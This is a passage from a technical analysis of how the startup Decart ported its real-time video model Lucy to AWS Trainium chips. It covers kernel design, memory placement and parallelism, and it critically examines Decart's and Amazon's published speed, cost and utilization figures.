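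Decart's product page now gives the cost of real-time video as one cent a second, or $36 an hour, which is 144 times the 2025 figure of 25 cents an hour. The newer figure may include a profit, and the newer models may need more computing per frame, but Decart has not explained the difference or shown how it arrived at 25 cents. A GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour would have to serve ten viewers at once to bring the cost down to 25 cents each. The MirageLSD report describes small batches and a model spread over several GPUs, which would make this difficult.

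For a compute-bound video model, the cost of a frame depends on four things:

*cost per frame = (operations per frame × chip cost per second) ÷ (peak operations per second × MFU)*

Better kernels and compilers raise MFU, the share of the chip's peak throughput that the model uses. Shorter number formats raise that peak. Moving to a cheaper chip can reduce the cost per second. Distillation, pruning and smaller designs reduce the number of operations by changing the model itself.

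MFU cannot exceed 100%, so kernels and compilers alone can make a model 100 times cheaper to run only if it starts at an MFU of 1% or less. The speech model described earlier, for example, started below 0.1% and gained more than 100-fold in throughput, mainly through batching. A model that already runs at 20% can gain at most fivefold, or 20-fold if it also moves to a number format that is four times as fast.

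Changing the model can save far more. MirageLSD is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over several passes through the network. Decart used *shortcut distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one in fewer passes. It also used *pruning*, which removes weights that contribute little, and then trained the model further so that it works without them. Decart has not said how many passes or weights it removed. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how a 100-fold saving could arise.

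| Change to a video model | Saving | Saving if the model is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation cuts 50 passes to 2 | 25-fold | none |
| Pruning halves the work in each pass | 2-fold | none |
| Better kernels and compiler double MFU | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| All three together | 100-fold | 2-fold |

Decart's results do not separate these effects. The MirageLSD report attributes a 16-fold improvement in responsiveness over earlier models to the combination of megakernels, pruning and distillation. Decart measures responsiveness as the longest time a user might wait for a reaction, so some of this improvement could come from generating one frame at a time. For example, if an older model produced video at the same 24 frames a second but in blocks of 16, each block would take 667 milliseconds, compared with 42 for a single frame. The frame-by-frame model would respond 16 times as fast, even though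 it produced no more video per chip and cost as much to run.

NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen* points out a similar problem. It compares a model that generates a whole clip at once with LongLive, which generates video in blocks. It warns against crediting the speed difference to distillation alone, because the two systems also differ in resolution, kernels and how they were timed.

The source of the saving matters to an inference platform because its customers have chosen a particular model, and many have tested their own products with it. If the platform replaces that model with a distilled one, customers have to repeat their tests and may find that the output is worse. *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* reports that existing ways of distilling video models often make motion less coherent and let errors build up in long videos. Distillation also requires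 training, which the platform may not have the data or permission to do. A company still designing its model has much more to gain because it can plan for the chip from the start, as Decart did with Lucy.

Shorter number formats and skipped attention calculations fall in between. They usually need no new architecture and often little or no retraining, but they can change the output, so a buyer with a fixed model still has to check output quality. The closest figure to a fixed-model result on Decart's product page is the speed of gpt-oss-120b, a language model. OpenAI has published the model's weights, so other companies can run it for comparison, although Decart does not state which number format it used or whether it otherwise changed the model.

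## How did Decart get its video model to run fast on Trainium?

Decart designed the architecture of its video model, Lucy, to suit Trainium. It also wrote kernels that keep a frame's intermediate results in the chip's SRAM and exchange data between cores during the calculation.

### From a first test to Lucy 2

Until the summer of 2025, Decart ran its models only on Nvidia GPUs. That summer an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference, and Decart agreed to test Trainium. The results exceeded expectations, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*.

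Decart started with Trainium2, the newest generation then on sale. Lucy reached up to 40 frames a second on it, according to a Decart announcement reported in TechBriefly's *Decart partners with AWS to boost real-time video AI capabilities* (2025). Decart then began adapting the model to Trainium3, aiming for 100 frames a second. The company probably had little time on the new chip before showing the results in public. When Trainium3 went on sale on 2 December 2025, AWS had only recently installed it in a few data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025).

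The public demonstration took place that same week at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Amazon invited him 26 days before his appearance, and that preparations started only 12 days before it. Amazon would not accept anything that worked "only 99.9% of the time", so the demonstration had 16 backup systems, which covered even the loss of Amazon's entire server farm.

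Orian Leitersdorf, Decart's chief scientist, gave a more technical talk at the conference, in session AIM201. He used Lucy to turn himself into a lizard in front of the audience. The picture was choppy, which he blamed on the conference Wi-Fi. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a machine-made transcript of the session. The transcript has some errors but is the fullest public account of how Lucy runs on Trainium.

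Dean Leitersdorf said that by December Decart was already one of the largest customers for Amazon's AI chips after Anthropic. On 26 January 2026, Decart released Lucy 2, which edits live 1080p video at 30 frames a second. The Decoder's *Decart's Lucy 2.0 transforms live video in real time using text prompts* reports that Lucy 2 runs on Trainium3. Decart's release post does not name the chip, but the company confirmed it in May.

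### Generating video one frame at a time

Many video models generate a whole clip at once, and every frame can influence every other, so no frame is ready until all of them are. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* that such a model takes 219 seconds to generate 128 frames. They trained a second model in which each frame depends only on earlier ones. It began showing video after 1.3 seconds and continued at 9.4 frames a second. That greatly shortens the wait for a clip, but it is still much too slow for editing a live camera feed.

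Lucy generates one frame at a time. In the AIM201 talk, Orian Leitersdorf described three steps for each frame:

1. An *encoder* turns the camera picture into a smaller grid of numbers. It is a convolutional network, a type of model that applies the same small filters across the whole picture.
2. A diffusion model generates the new frame, still in this smaller form, in several passes through a transformer. The encoded camera picture and the user's prompt guide every pass.
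3. A *decoder* turns the result back into a full-size picture.

These steps are enough to edit a single picture. In a video, though, a jacket that the model has turned red must stay the same red in the next frame. Lucy therefore stores intermediate results from the frames it has already generated in a KV cache, like the one in a language model, and the transformer uses them whenever it works on a new frame.

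Because the two kinds of model share this structure, much of the software for running language models is also useful for video, as NVIDIA explains. But at each step, a language model usually makes one pass through its transformer to produce a token, while Lucy makes several to produce a frame and then runs the decoder.

Using earlier frames also causes drift. Each generated frame has small flaws, and the next frame builds on them until the picture is badly degraded. To prevent this, Decart shows the model damaged or imperfect earlier frames during training, so that it learns to correct flaws instead of copying them.

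### The time limit for each frame

The transformer can't start a frame until the previous one is finished, which rules out a common way of speeding up video. GeekRadar notes that a service exporting a recorded clip can work on several frames at once and finish them at a steady rate, even if each one takes a long time. Lucy's encoder and decoder could work on neighboring frames in this way, but the diffusion passes have to run in order. If the passes for one frame take 40 milliseconds, the stream cannot exceed 25 frames a second, however many other chips are free, so the only way to raise that limit is to finish each frame sooner.

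A rough calculation shows how little time that leaves. Decart has not published Lucy's size, so the table describes an invented model.

| Invented video model | |
|---|---|
| Patches in one encoded frame | 4,000 |
| Numbers describing each patch | 2,000 |
| Layers in the transformer | 40 |
| Passes per frame | 4 |
| Weights | about 2 billion |

The model has 40 layers and makes four passes per frame, so the chip runs 160 layers for every frame. Each layer can take at most about 208 microseconds at 30 frames a second, or about 62 at 100 frames a second. If the chip pauses for 5 microseconds between kernels and each layer needs several kernels, the pauses alone take up a large part of that time.

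In its MirageLSD report, Decart argued that GPUs are poorly suited to this kind of work because their designers prioritize high throughput on large batches. A service that runs large batches can tolerate a few microseconds of overhead per kernel because it spreads them over many users. Decart had already used megakernels to reduce this overhead on Nvidia chips. On Trainium, it could also change where the data was kept during the calculation.

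### Keeping a frame's data in SRAM

*Activations are the intermediate results that a model calculates for a particular input. The model calculates new activations for every frame, while its weights stay the same. Inside each layer, many transformers temporarily expand the description of a patch to four times its normal length. In the invented model, that is 8,000 numbers for each of 4,000 patches, which take up 64 megabytes in a 16-bit format.

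Without kernel fusion, writing the intermediate result to HBM and reading it back takes about 26 microseconds at Trainium3's rated 4.9 terabytes a second. If every layer makes four such round trips, a frame requires 640 of them, which take about 17 milliseconds in total. If a frame has to be ready in 10 milliseconds, the memory transfers alone would exceed that limit.

This assumes that the memory reaches its full rated speed and that the chip does nothing else during the transfers. In practice, the chip could do some arithmetic at the same time, but that is hard with a single frame because the next operation usually needs the data being transferred.

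Orian Leitersdorf said that the delay from moving data to and from HBM had been one of Decart's biggest problems on earlier hardware. On Trainium, Decart avoids these transfers by keeping the activations in SRAM from one operation to the next. In a statement on AWS's customer page, Dean Leitersdorf also named the chip's memory design as a reason for the speed.

The design helps because Trainium3 divides its SRAM among only eight NeuronCores. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* describes the chip as two pieces of silicon with four cores each. A 64-megabyte activation is too big for one core's 32 megabytes of SRAM, but divided among all eight it takes up 8 megabytes in each and leaves three-quarters of the space free.

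Nvidia's H100 spreads its arithmetic over 132 smaller processors, each with its own 256 kilobytes of fast memory. Split evenly among them, the same activation would take about 485 kilobytes per processor, nearly twice what fits. The activation is also too big for the 50-megabyte cache that all the processors share.

Trainium's advantage shrinks when several chips work on one frame. With eight H100s, each processor would have to hold only about 61 kilobytes of the activation, plus weights and other data. Keeping activations on the chip is clearly possible on a GPU, but it is easier on Trainium because there are fewer pieces to coordinate.

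According to Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) in *AWS Challenger*, GPUs began as graphics chips that run very large numbers of small threads, and Nvidia later added units for multiplying and moving blocks of numbers called tiles. Annapurna designed Trainium around tiles from the beginning. They add that this design used to make software for Trainium very difficult to write, though they think that is no longer true.

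### What still comes from HBM

Orian Leitersdorf said that Decart avoids HBM completely, but this probably applies only to the activations. The weights of a model with 2 billion one-byte parameters are too large to fit in a Trainium3's SRAM, since they take up 2 gigabytes, about eight times its capacity.

The cache is even larger. In the invented model, it takes up 1.28 gigabytes per earlier frame, or 6.4 gigabytes for five. Reading the weights and the cache once per pass takes nearly 7 milliseconds per frame on one chip.

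Unlike activations, weights and cached frames exist before the pass begins, so the chip can fetch those for the next layer while it calculates the current one. Trainium3 has 128 separate engines that can move this data without interrupting the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found in their tests that Trainium can use the full HBM bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, and that Nvidia's GPUs cannot. Annapurna engineers helped check these experiments.

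If activations rarely use HBM, more of its bandwidth is available for other work. At re:Invent, Dean Leitersdorf described a megakernel for Trainium that runs three parts of Decart's system at the same time on one chip: a language model, the video model and an encoder that connects them. Systems normally run such parts one after another. Running them together makes sense because a language model that writes one token at a time mostly waits for memory, while the video model mostly does arithmetic. Decart has not published the megakernel or said how much time it saves.

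### Dividing a frame among cores and chips

Even with perfect use of memory, one chip could not run the invented model at 100 frames a second, which allows 10 milliseconds per frame. Each frame needs about 187 trillion operations, including attention to five earlier frames. One Trainium3 would take 74 milliseconds at its rated FP8 speed. Eight chips would take about 9 milliseconds if they could divide the work evenly and without delay. Orian Leitersdorf said that Decart divides the work using tensor parallelism and context parallelism. Both methods can divide work among the cores of one chip as well as among several chips. He did not say how many chips serve one viewer.

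*Tensor parallelism* divides the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations *X* by a matrix *W*, applies a simple function *f* to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *V*. Two chips can each take half the columns of *W* and the matching half of the rows of *V*:

*chip 1: Z₁ = f(X × W₁) × V₁*

*chip 2: Z₂ = f(X × W₂) × V₂*

*result: Z = Z₁ + Z₂*

The two chips work independently until the end, when they add their results in an *all-reduce*, an exchange that gives every chip the sum. Each chip reads only half the weights, so the reading time also falls by half. With enough chips, each one's share of the weights could fit in SRAM.

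*Context parallelism* divides the frame's patches among the chips, and each chip runs its share through the whole layer. The chips can work independently until the model reaches attention, which compares every patch with all the others. For this step, the model calculates a *key* and a *value* for each patch. It uses the keys to decide which patches are relevant to one another, then combines the information in the values. Every chip therefore needs the keys and values from all the other chips, and it collects them in an exchange called an *all-gather*.

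In the invented model, the keys and values for a new frame take up 32 megabytes per layer. Each of eight chips calculates 4 megabytes and has to receive the other 28. At 2 terabytes a second, that takes 14 microseconds per layer, or more than 2 milliseconds per frame. If the chips stopped calculating during the exchange, the total would rise from about 9 milliseconds to more than 11, too slow for 100 frames a second. Waiting for the trips to HBM would also add about 2 milliseconds, even with the trips divided among eight chips.

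Decart avoids the first delay by calculating during the exchange, as it did on Nvidia GPUs. While keys and values are arriving, a chip can start comparing its patches with the ones it already has. On a GPU, the processors that do the arithmetic often also have to handle communication. Trainium has separate units, which AWS calls CC-Cores, to coordinate these exchanges, so the tensor engines can keep multiplying.

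Orian Leitersdorf said that the exchanges therefore have no effect on the speed of the computation. This may be true of Lucy, but in other programs an exchange can slow the computation, because it moves data into and out of memory and can compete with the transfers that the arithmetic depends on. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes a feature that sorts data transfers into four priority classes, and recommends it particularly for programs that compute and communicate at the same time. Programmers could not yet control the feature directly from NKI when AWS wrote the guide.

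Trainium3 also shortens the exchanges themselves. In Trainium2 servers, each chip had direct links to only some of the others, so data often passed through other chips on the way. Trainium3 servers use switches that connect the chips much more directly. Colin Brace, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, said in the AIM201 session that this makes the delay of an all-gather up to six times shorter and that of an all-reduce up to two times shorter. The all-gather, which improves more, is the exchange that context parallelism needs.

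### Writing the kernels in NKI

Decart wrote its kernels in NKI so that it could decide where to store activations and when to start an exchange, instead of leaving those decisions to a compiler.

A NeuronCore has several engines, and an NKI program can give instructions to each. The *tensor engine* multiplies matrices. One instruction loads a block of the first matrix into a 128-by-128 grid of arithmetic units, where it stays. Another instruction streams a block of the second matrix through the grid. The results go into a separate 2-megabyte memory that can add them to earlier results.

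A *vector engine* then handles operations in which each result depends on several numbers, such as rescaling a whole row. A *scalar engine* applies functions to one number at a time. The kernel can leave the output in SRAM, where the tensor engine can use it for the next multiplication.

The engines work at very different speeds. According to AWS, the tensor engine in each core can do 315 trillion operations a second in the eight-bit MXFP8 format, while the vector and scalar engines can each do 1.2 trillion. One operation on the vector engine takes as long as about 260 on the tensor engine, so a fairly small amount of work on the slower engines can leave the tensor engine idle. Attention is a typical example because it requires an exponential for every score. Trainium3 has a new vector instruction that calculates exponentials four times as fast as the scalar engine does.

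Decart's engineers looked for such delays with Amazon's profiler, a program that records what each engine is doing at every moment. Orian Leitersdorf called it one of the most helpful parts of working with Trainium. If the profiler shows the tensor engine waiting for the vector engine, an engineer can change the order of the work or move some of it to another engine. Moving work is easier on Trainium3, where the scalar engine can carry out some of the vector engine's instructions.

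Joe Rowell, an engineer at Poolside, which trains its own large AI models, described a more gradual approach in the same session. His team starts with ordinary PyTorch code, lets the compiler translate it, and normally uses NKI only for the last 10% of performance. He advised anyone moving a model to Trainium to ask AWS for help, which he said he still sometimes needs himself. Decart relied on NKI much more heavily because it wanted to control the path of the data through the whole model. Dean Leitersdorf said the move went much faster than Decart had expected, but the company had also worked closely with Amazon's engineers.

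### Fitting the model to the chip

Orian Leitersdorf described first understanding the hardware, then working out the best way to place the model on it, and then writing that plan in NKI. For Lucy 2, Decart combined this with co-design, so it could also change layers that fitted the chip badly.

The best width for a layer can depend on the number format. The tensor engine multiplies and adds numbers in groups of 128 in 16-bit formats and groups of 512 in MXFP8. A layer 640 numbers wide fills exactly five groups in a 16-bit format. In MXFP8 it needs two groups, and the second is three-quarters empty, which wastes 37.5% of the capacity. A designer who plans to use MXFP8 should therefore choose a width such as 512 or 1,024, which wastes nothing in either format, before training begins.

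Decart has not said which dimensions it changed for Trainium or which number format Lucy 2 uses there, but its earlier work on Nvidia chips gives some idea of what it may have done. For MirageLSD, Decart sized the model's weight matrices to suit fixed properties of the GPU and removed weights in a way that let the GPU's hardware skip the resulting zeros. Trainium3 also has hardware for skipping zeros, so Decart could have used the same method, though it would have had to recheck the details for the new chip.

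Orian Leitersdorf said Lucy could use about 80% of the chip's rated arithmetic speed because of design choices in what the transcript calls the "training architecture". He almost certainly said "Trainium architecture", since he went on to describe the chip's cores, memory and communication units. He was therefore giving much of the credit to Amazon's hardware, in a session that Amazon had organized.

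Decart can use a faster chip to improve its video instead of producing more frames. If a model takes 10 milliseconds per frame and the product needs a frame only every 33, Decart can use the remaining time for a larger model or a sharper picture. Dean Leitersdorf told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by TechBriefly, that Trainium allowed Decart to run a bigger and smarter model that "doesn't crash quickly". Before what he called the breakthrough, the video turned to noise within two seconds.

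The first part of this is plausible, because a larger model may well make fewer mistakes that build up over time. But Trainium cannot have been the main fix for drift. Decart had already announced in July 2025 that MirageLSD could generate video of unlimited length on Nvidia GPUs, and attributed this to training the model on damaged frames.

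## What results has the work on Trainium produced, and what do the figures show?

Decart's best published result on Trainium is live video at about 100 frames a second, nearly four times the highest rate it had reached on a GPU. Amazon says the cost is half that of GPUs. All performance figures for Decart's models on Trainium come from Decart or Amazon, and neither has described its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

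Dean Leitersdorf gave the most exact numbers. In December 2025 he told Calcalist that Decart's video had reached at most 26 frames a second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium. On AWS's customer page, he says that in "early testing" Trainium delivered up to four times the frame rate of "top GPUs" at twice the cost efficiency, and latency fell from 40 milliseconds to 10. When Amazon announced the Trainium3 servers, also in December, it credited Decart with "4x faster frame generation at half the cost of GPUs". The table adds two figures from Decart's website and one from the AIM201 talk.

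| Figure | Who gave it, and when | Model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 101 frames a second, against 26 | Dean Leitersdorf in Calcalist, December 2025 | Live video model, version not named | Unnamed GPU |
| Up to 4 times the frame rate, 2 times the cost efficiency, latency of 10 ms instead of 40 | Dean Leitersdorf on AWS's customer page, undated | "Real-time video models" | "Top GPUs" |
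| 4 times as fast at half the cost | Amazon, December 2025 | Live video model, version not named | "GPUs" |
| Trainium3 twice as fast as Trainium2, and Trainium2 twice as fast as GPUs | Orian Leitersdorf in the AIM201 talk, December 2025 | Lucy 2, before release | "State-of-the-art GPUs" |
| MFU above 80% | Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs, in Decart's announcement, May 2026 | Lucy 2 | The chip's peak, number format not given |
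| 30 times the frame rate | Decart's product page, undated | Not named | "Baseline" |

### Do the speed figures agree?

Dividing 101 by 26 gives 3.9, which fits the fourfold claim. The latency figures also fit, since a model that generates one frame at a time produces 25 frames a second at 40 milliseconds per frame and 100 at 10 milliseconds. These are probably one test result expressed in three ways, so they aren't independent evidence. If so, the 40 milliseconds was the time on the GPU, although GeekRadar's wording suggests it was an earlier time on Trainium.

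Orian Leitersdorf's two doublings also amount to a fourfold speedup, but the individual steps do not match Decart's other figures. If the GPU runs at 26 frames a second, two doublings would give 52 on Trainium2 and 104 on Trainium3. Decart's announcement that same week gave only 40 for Trainium2, about 1.5 times the GPU's speed, which makes the step up to Trainium3 about 2.5-fold. Rounding could explain some of the difference, and the two sets of figures may also describe different versions of Lucy.

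Sources differ on whether Lucy had reached 100 frames a second by then. Dean Leitersdorf said on stage at re:Invent that Decart was "on a path to" a fourfold gain, and TechBriefly described 100 frames a second as a goal, but Amazon's announcement presented the gain as one Decart was already achieving. In May 2026 Decart said that DOS 2.0 could run full-HD video models at up to 100 frames a second, but did not say on which chip.

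The 30-fold gain is harder to interpret because Decart specifies neither the model nor the baseline. If it refers to the same model at 101 frames a second, the baseline ran at about 3.4 frames a second, roughly an eighth of the GPU's speed, though Decart has not published that number. The baseline would presumably be the model as Amazon's compiler first translated it, before Decart wrote its own kernels.

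Such a slow start is plausible. *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026) describes running LTX-2.5, a model that generates video and sound together, on a Trainium3 machine that the AI company Hugging Face had on loan. Corvoysier had only five days left with the machine when he started. The first working version took 5 minutes and 20 seconds to make a 10-second clip at 960 by 544 pixels, according to oaoage's *LTX-2.5* (2026). The final version took 22 to 23 seconds, about one-fourteenth as long, even though each frame had four times as many pixels.

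Much of the time he saved had little to do with the chip's arithmetic. The time spent on the host computer, for example, fell from about 280 seconds to 8. A large gain over an untuned version may therefore mostly reflect how slow that version was. The fourfold figure is more useful for choosing between Trainium and a GPU, provided the comparison was fair.

### Was the comparison with GPUs fair?

Decart has not named the GPU, which matters because Nvidia's chips differ greatly in speed. Assuming the comparison was between one Trainium3 and one H100, both running in FP8, Trainium3's peak is only about 1.3 times the H100's rated 1,979 teraflops. If Lucy used 80% of Trainium3's peak and ran four times as fast as on the H100, it must have used only about 25% of the H100's peak. On a newer GPU with a higher peak, it would have used an even smaller share.

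A utilization of 25% is believable for live video, where a GPU loses a lot of time to memory transfers and gaps between kernels. At that level, the result depends heavily on how well Decart had tuned the GPU version. Decart may have tuned it well, as it had been writing GPU kernels since its founding, and 26 frames a second is close to the speed of MirageLSD, for which it wrote megakernels. But Decart designed Lucy 2 to suit Trainium, and a model designed for one chip may run badly on another. A fairer test would compare Lucy 2 on Trainium with a second model designed for the GPU, at equal picture quality.

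The companies give no resolution, batch size or measure of picture quality. Halving a picture's width and height leaves a quarter as many patches to process, which could produce a fourfold gain by itself. Nothing suggests that Decart did this, but the published figures don't rule it out. Batching could also distort the comparison, since a GPU that serves several viewers at once gives each fewer frames.

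Decart's GPU results have also improved since then. Decart's *Closing the Latency Gap*, from March 2026, reports that Lucy generated each frame in under 30 milliseconds on Nvidia GPUs and ran at a steady 29 to 30 frames a second. Decart ran these tests with Comcast, the American cable company, and again didn't name the GPU or the version of Lucy. The Trainium figure of 101 frames a second is 3.4 times the GPU figure of 30. Trainium's true advantage may be smaller, because the video stream probably ran at 30 frames a second, which would have capped the GPU's measured speed.

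Tests of other video models make a fourfold speed advantage look unusual. Yotta Labs (2026) timed six image and video models on the H100, Nvidia's newer B300, Trainium2 and Trainium3. The newest and most expensive hardware had the highest raw speed, but Trainium produced more per dollar on all six models. Yotta Labs ran the models on Trainium with specialized software called Difflet and on the GPUs with Hugging Face's standard program. Better GPU software might therefore narrow Trainium's cost advantage, and it would put Trainium further behind in raw speed.

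### What does "half the cost" mean?

The cost claim makes it doubtful that Decart compared a single Trainium3 with a single GPU. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour and produces 25 frames a second, it produces 90,000 frames an hour. At 100 frames a second, Trainium produces 360,000. At half the GPU's cost per frame, those would cost $6, so the Trainium hardware must rent for twice as much per hour as the GPU. Unless a single Trainium3 rents for twice as much as the GPU, Decart used more than one, and the gain per chip was less than fourfold.

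"Half the cost" could instead refer to the hourly price. Each frame would then cost an eighth as much, and Amazon would probably have advertised that. The phrase "2x better cost efficiency" on AWS's page also fits the cost per frame better. The two figures could also come from different settings, for example one chosen for speed and another for cost.

Neither company says what prices it used. Amazon sets the price of Trainium and could give an important partner a discount, which may account for part of the saving. The figure also seems to cover only the hardware. A customer would need to add the cost of the engineers who write the kernels. That cost is small per frame for a popular service but could exceed the saving for a small one.

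### What does the 80% MFU figure cover?

An MFU of 80% would be very high, as the industry considers 40 to 50% well optimized, according to an Amazon article on world models. Bshara's figure for Lucy 2 matches the one Orian Leitersdorf gave in December, but on stage Dean Leitersdorf called the figure "Tensor Core utilization", which is a different measure.

An outsider can't work out how much arithmetic Lucy 2 does from the percentage without knowing the number format. On one Trainium3, 80% of the BF16 peak is 537 teraflops, and 80% of the FP8 peak is 2,014. If the model ran in FP8 and someone divided by the BF16 peak, the reported 80% would be only 21% of the chip's FP8 peak. That mistake seems unlikely, given how well Bshara and Orian Leitersdorf know the chip.

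A bigger uncertainty is whether the figure covers only the time the chip is working or also the time it is idle. Decart released Lucy 2 as a model that edits video at 30 frames a second. If each frame takes 10 milliseconds to process, a chip that serves one viewer is then idle for about 23 milliseconds until the next frame. An MFU of 80% during the work would average 24% over the whole interval.

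To keep the average near 80%, Decart would have to fit about three viewers into each interval, or run a larger model that needs nearly the whole interval. Decart says Lucy responds in under 30 milliseconds, which suggests a larger model or a sharper picture than in the early test. Decart hasn't said how many viewers share a chip. Bshara called the high MFU "real money saved", but the saving depends on this average, which also falls when there are too few viewers to keep the chips busy.

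### How much credit belongs to the chip?

The fourfold gain reflects a different chip, new kernels and possibly changes to the model. The 30-fold figure may come closer to isolating the effect of the software, since both versions ran on Trainium, but only if Decart left the model unchanged.

Orian Leitersdorf reported a nearly twofold speedup from Trainium2 to Trainium3, and the new chip could account for almost all of it. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists 1.7 times the memory bandwidth and 1.5 times the memory of Trainium2, and the FP8 peak is 1.9 times as high. A compute-bound model in FP8 would therefore run almost twice as fast if the software were equally good on both chips. In BF16, where the peak barely changed, most of the speedup would have to come from something other than peak compute.

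OpenAI's gpt-oss gained even more from the new chip. Amazon reports that the model has three times the throughput per chip on Trainium3 servers as on Trainium2 servers, and responds four times as fast.

Work at Anthropic shows how a chip can gain more than its specifications suggest. Kazuya's transcript of another re:Invent session includes a talk by Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's work on running its Claude models on Trainium. Gray took the audience through a kernel that performs attention and the large matrix multiplications before and after it. His team made three main changes on Trainium2:

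- It moved the first matrix multiplication from BF16 to FP8, which doubled its speed.
- It replaced many small transfers between two on-chip memories with fewer, larger ones, which made attention 13% faster.
- It sent data directly from one chip's SRAM to another's, without the usual detour through HBM at each end.

After these changes, the kernel used the tensor engine about 60% of the time on Trainium2 and over 90% on Trainium3. Gray attributed the increase to faster vector and scalar engines, faster communication, and circuits that convert numbers to FP8 and back. On Trainium2, the tensor engine often had to wait for this work.

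These two gains multiply. If the kernel ran entirely in FP8 and the tensor engine did equally useful work on both chips, raising utilization from 60% to 90% on a chip with 1.9 times the peak speed would make the kernel about 2.9 times as fast, close to the threefold gain for gpt-oss. Decart's smaller gain of 2 to 2.5 times may mean that Lucy already used Trainium2 well.

Anthropic's 90% and Decart's 80% measure different things, so comparing them does not show whose software uses the chip better. *Tensor-engine utilization* normally means the share of time in which the tensor engine is busy, whether or not its work is useful. Gray's figure also covers one kernel, while MFU usually covers a whole model. If such kernels take up 80% of a model's running time and the tensor engine is idle for the rest, it is busy for only 72% of the run. If a tenth of its operations are also padding, MFU is at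 most 65%. The number format matters too, because a tensor engine that multiplies 16-bit numbers without a pause has a utilization of 100% but reaches only 27% of the FP8 peak.

If Decart's 80% covers all of Lucy 2, it is probably the harder result to achieve. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, said in the same session that Decart had built its entire model in NKI and got further in three to four months than he had expected.

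Amazon reports that Odyssey, another start-up that builds world models, also reached 80% MFU on Trainium3, and quotes Diamant as saying that Odyssey needed little help. Amazon was apparently describing training, which is easier to keep efficient because no viewer is waiting and the batches can be large. Still, Odyssey reached this level without Decart's software, which suggests that Trainium3 suits world models. Both teams are highly skilled, so an ordinary customer may not do as well.

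The low cost of Trainium3 doesn't depend on Decart either. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on several accelerators and compared the results per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes buying and running the hardware. Trainium3, running vLLM, did better than every other accelerator except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin. Chen and colleagues credit Amazon's cheap supply chain as well as the chip's design, and do not mention Decart's software. The test used a language model, so it doesn't show how much Trainium saves on live video.

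### Newer versions of Lucy

Decart has published little about how fast the versions released since the early tests run on Trainium. Lucy 2.5, released in July 2026, runs at the same speed and resolution as Lucy 2. In the release post, Decart promises lower latency but gives no figure for it, on Trainium or any other chip. Decart's website now offers Lucy 2.6.

According to Decart's product page, Lucy can edit video in under 40 milliseconds at up to 100 frames a second. Each frame can take longer than the 10 milliseconds between frames because the encoder, the diffusion model and the decoder can work on different frames at the same time. If each needs 10 milliseconds, a frame takes 30 milliseconds to pass through all three, and a new one comes out every 10. The two numbers could also come from different chips or versions.

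### The delay a viewer sees

The drop from 40 milliseconds to 10 is only in the time taken to process each frame. If a camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, a model that takes 40 falls steadily behind unless it skips frames, while one that takes 10 keeps up easily. GeekRadar points out that Decart has not published the full delay between a person's movement and the moment a viewer sees it, which Decart calls "glass-to-glass" latency (from the camera's lens to the screen).

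Suppose the camera takes 33 milliseconds, compressing and decompressing the video takes 20, the network 20, buffering 20 and the screen 15, for a total of 108 milliseconds. Processing brings the total to 148 milliseconds on the slower system and 118 on the faster one. Cutting processing time by 75%, from 40 milliseconds to 10, therefore reduces the viewer's delay by only about 20%.

In Decart's tests with Comcast, placing the GPUs inside Comcast's network, closer to users, cut the network round trip to about 20 milliseconds. Frames also arrive at uneven intervals, so Decart holds them briefly in a buffer and passes them to the GPU at a steady rate, which adds a delay that Decart doesn't specify. The video stayed at 29 to 30 frames a second when arrival times varied by 10 milliseconds, but dropped to between 14 and 17 when they varied by 45. A faster accelerator would not have prevented this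 drop, because the frames were arriving too irregularly.

The location of the chips can therefore matter as much as their speed. If a Trainium server takes 10 milliseconds per frame and the network round trip takes 40, the total delay is 50 milliseconds. A nearby GPU that takes 30 milliseconds per frame, with a round trip of 20, has the same delay. So far, customers can get Trainium only through AWS, while Nvidia GPUs are available from AWS and many other companies, so some viewers may be closer to a GPU.

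## How easily does DOS move a model from one kind of chip to another?

Decart says DOS lets a model move between Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Trainium. It has described only one move in any detail, that of its video model Lucy from Nvidia chips to Trainium, which took months of manual work.

GeekRadar distinguishes compatibility, which is whether familiar code can run on a new chip, from optimization, which is how well it runs. A model is compatible once every operation in it has a working kernel on the new chip, even if those kernels leave the chip idle most of the time. The LTX-2.5 video model described earlier ran on Trainium3 within days, but the first working version took about 14 times as long to make a clip as the final one, which would have made even a much cheaper chip a bad buy.

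### What has to be redone

Attention shows why a kernel that is fast on one chip can be slow on another. Suppose a model with 32 attention heads reads 8,192 tokens. In each head, every token has a *query*, which the model compares with the keys of all the tokens to decide which values to use. If each query, key and value has 128 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, the keys and values for one head take up 4.2 megabytes.

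On an H100, a typical kernel splits each head's queries into 64 blocks, 2,048 in all, and spreads them over the chip's 132 small processors. One head's keys and values are far too big for a processor's 256 kilobytes of fast memory, so the processor must reload them piece by piece for each new block of queries. It hides much of the loading time by switching between groups of threads.

On Trainium3, each of the eight NeuronCores could take four heads. A head's keys and values fit easily into a core's 32 megabytes of SRAM, so the core can load them once and use them for all 64 blocks of queries. The programmer still has to keep the tensor engine busy with one block while the slower engines calculate exponentials for another. The memory layout also changes, because the tensor engine adds up numbers across the 128 rows of the SRAM and attention's two multiplications add along different directions.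 The kernel therefore has to arrange the scores from the first multiplication to suit the second.

A TPU has only one or two large cores, which work through the heads in turn. The main task on a TPU is to choose the size and order of the blocks so that the next one arrives in time. Most TPU users leave that choice to a compiler.

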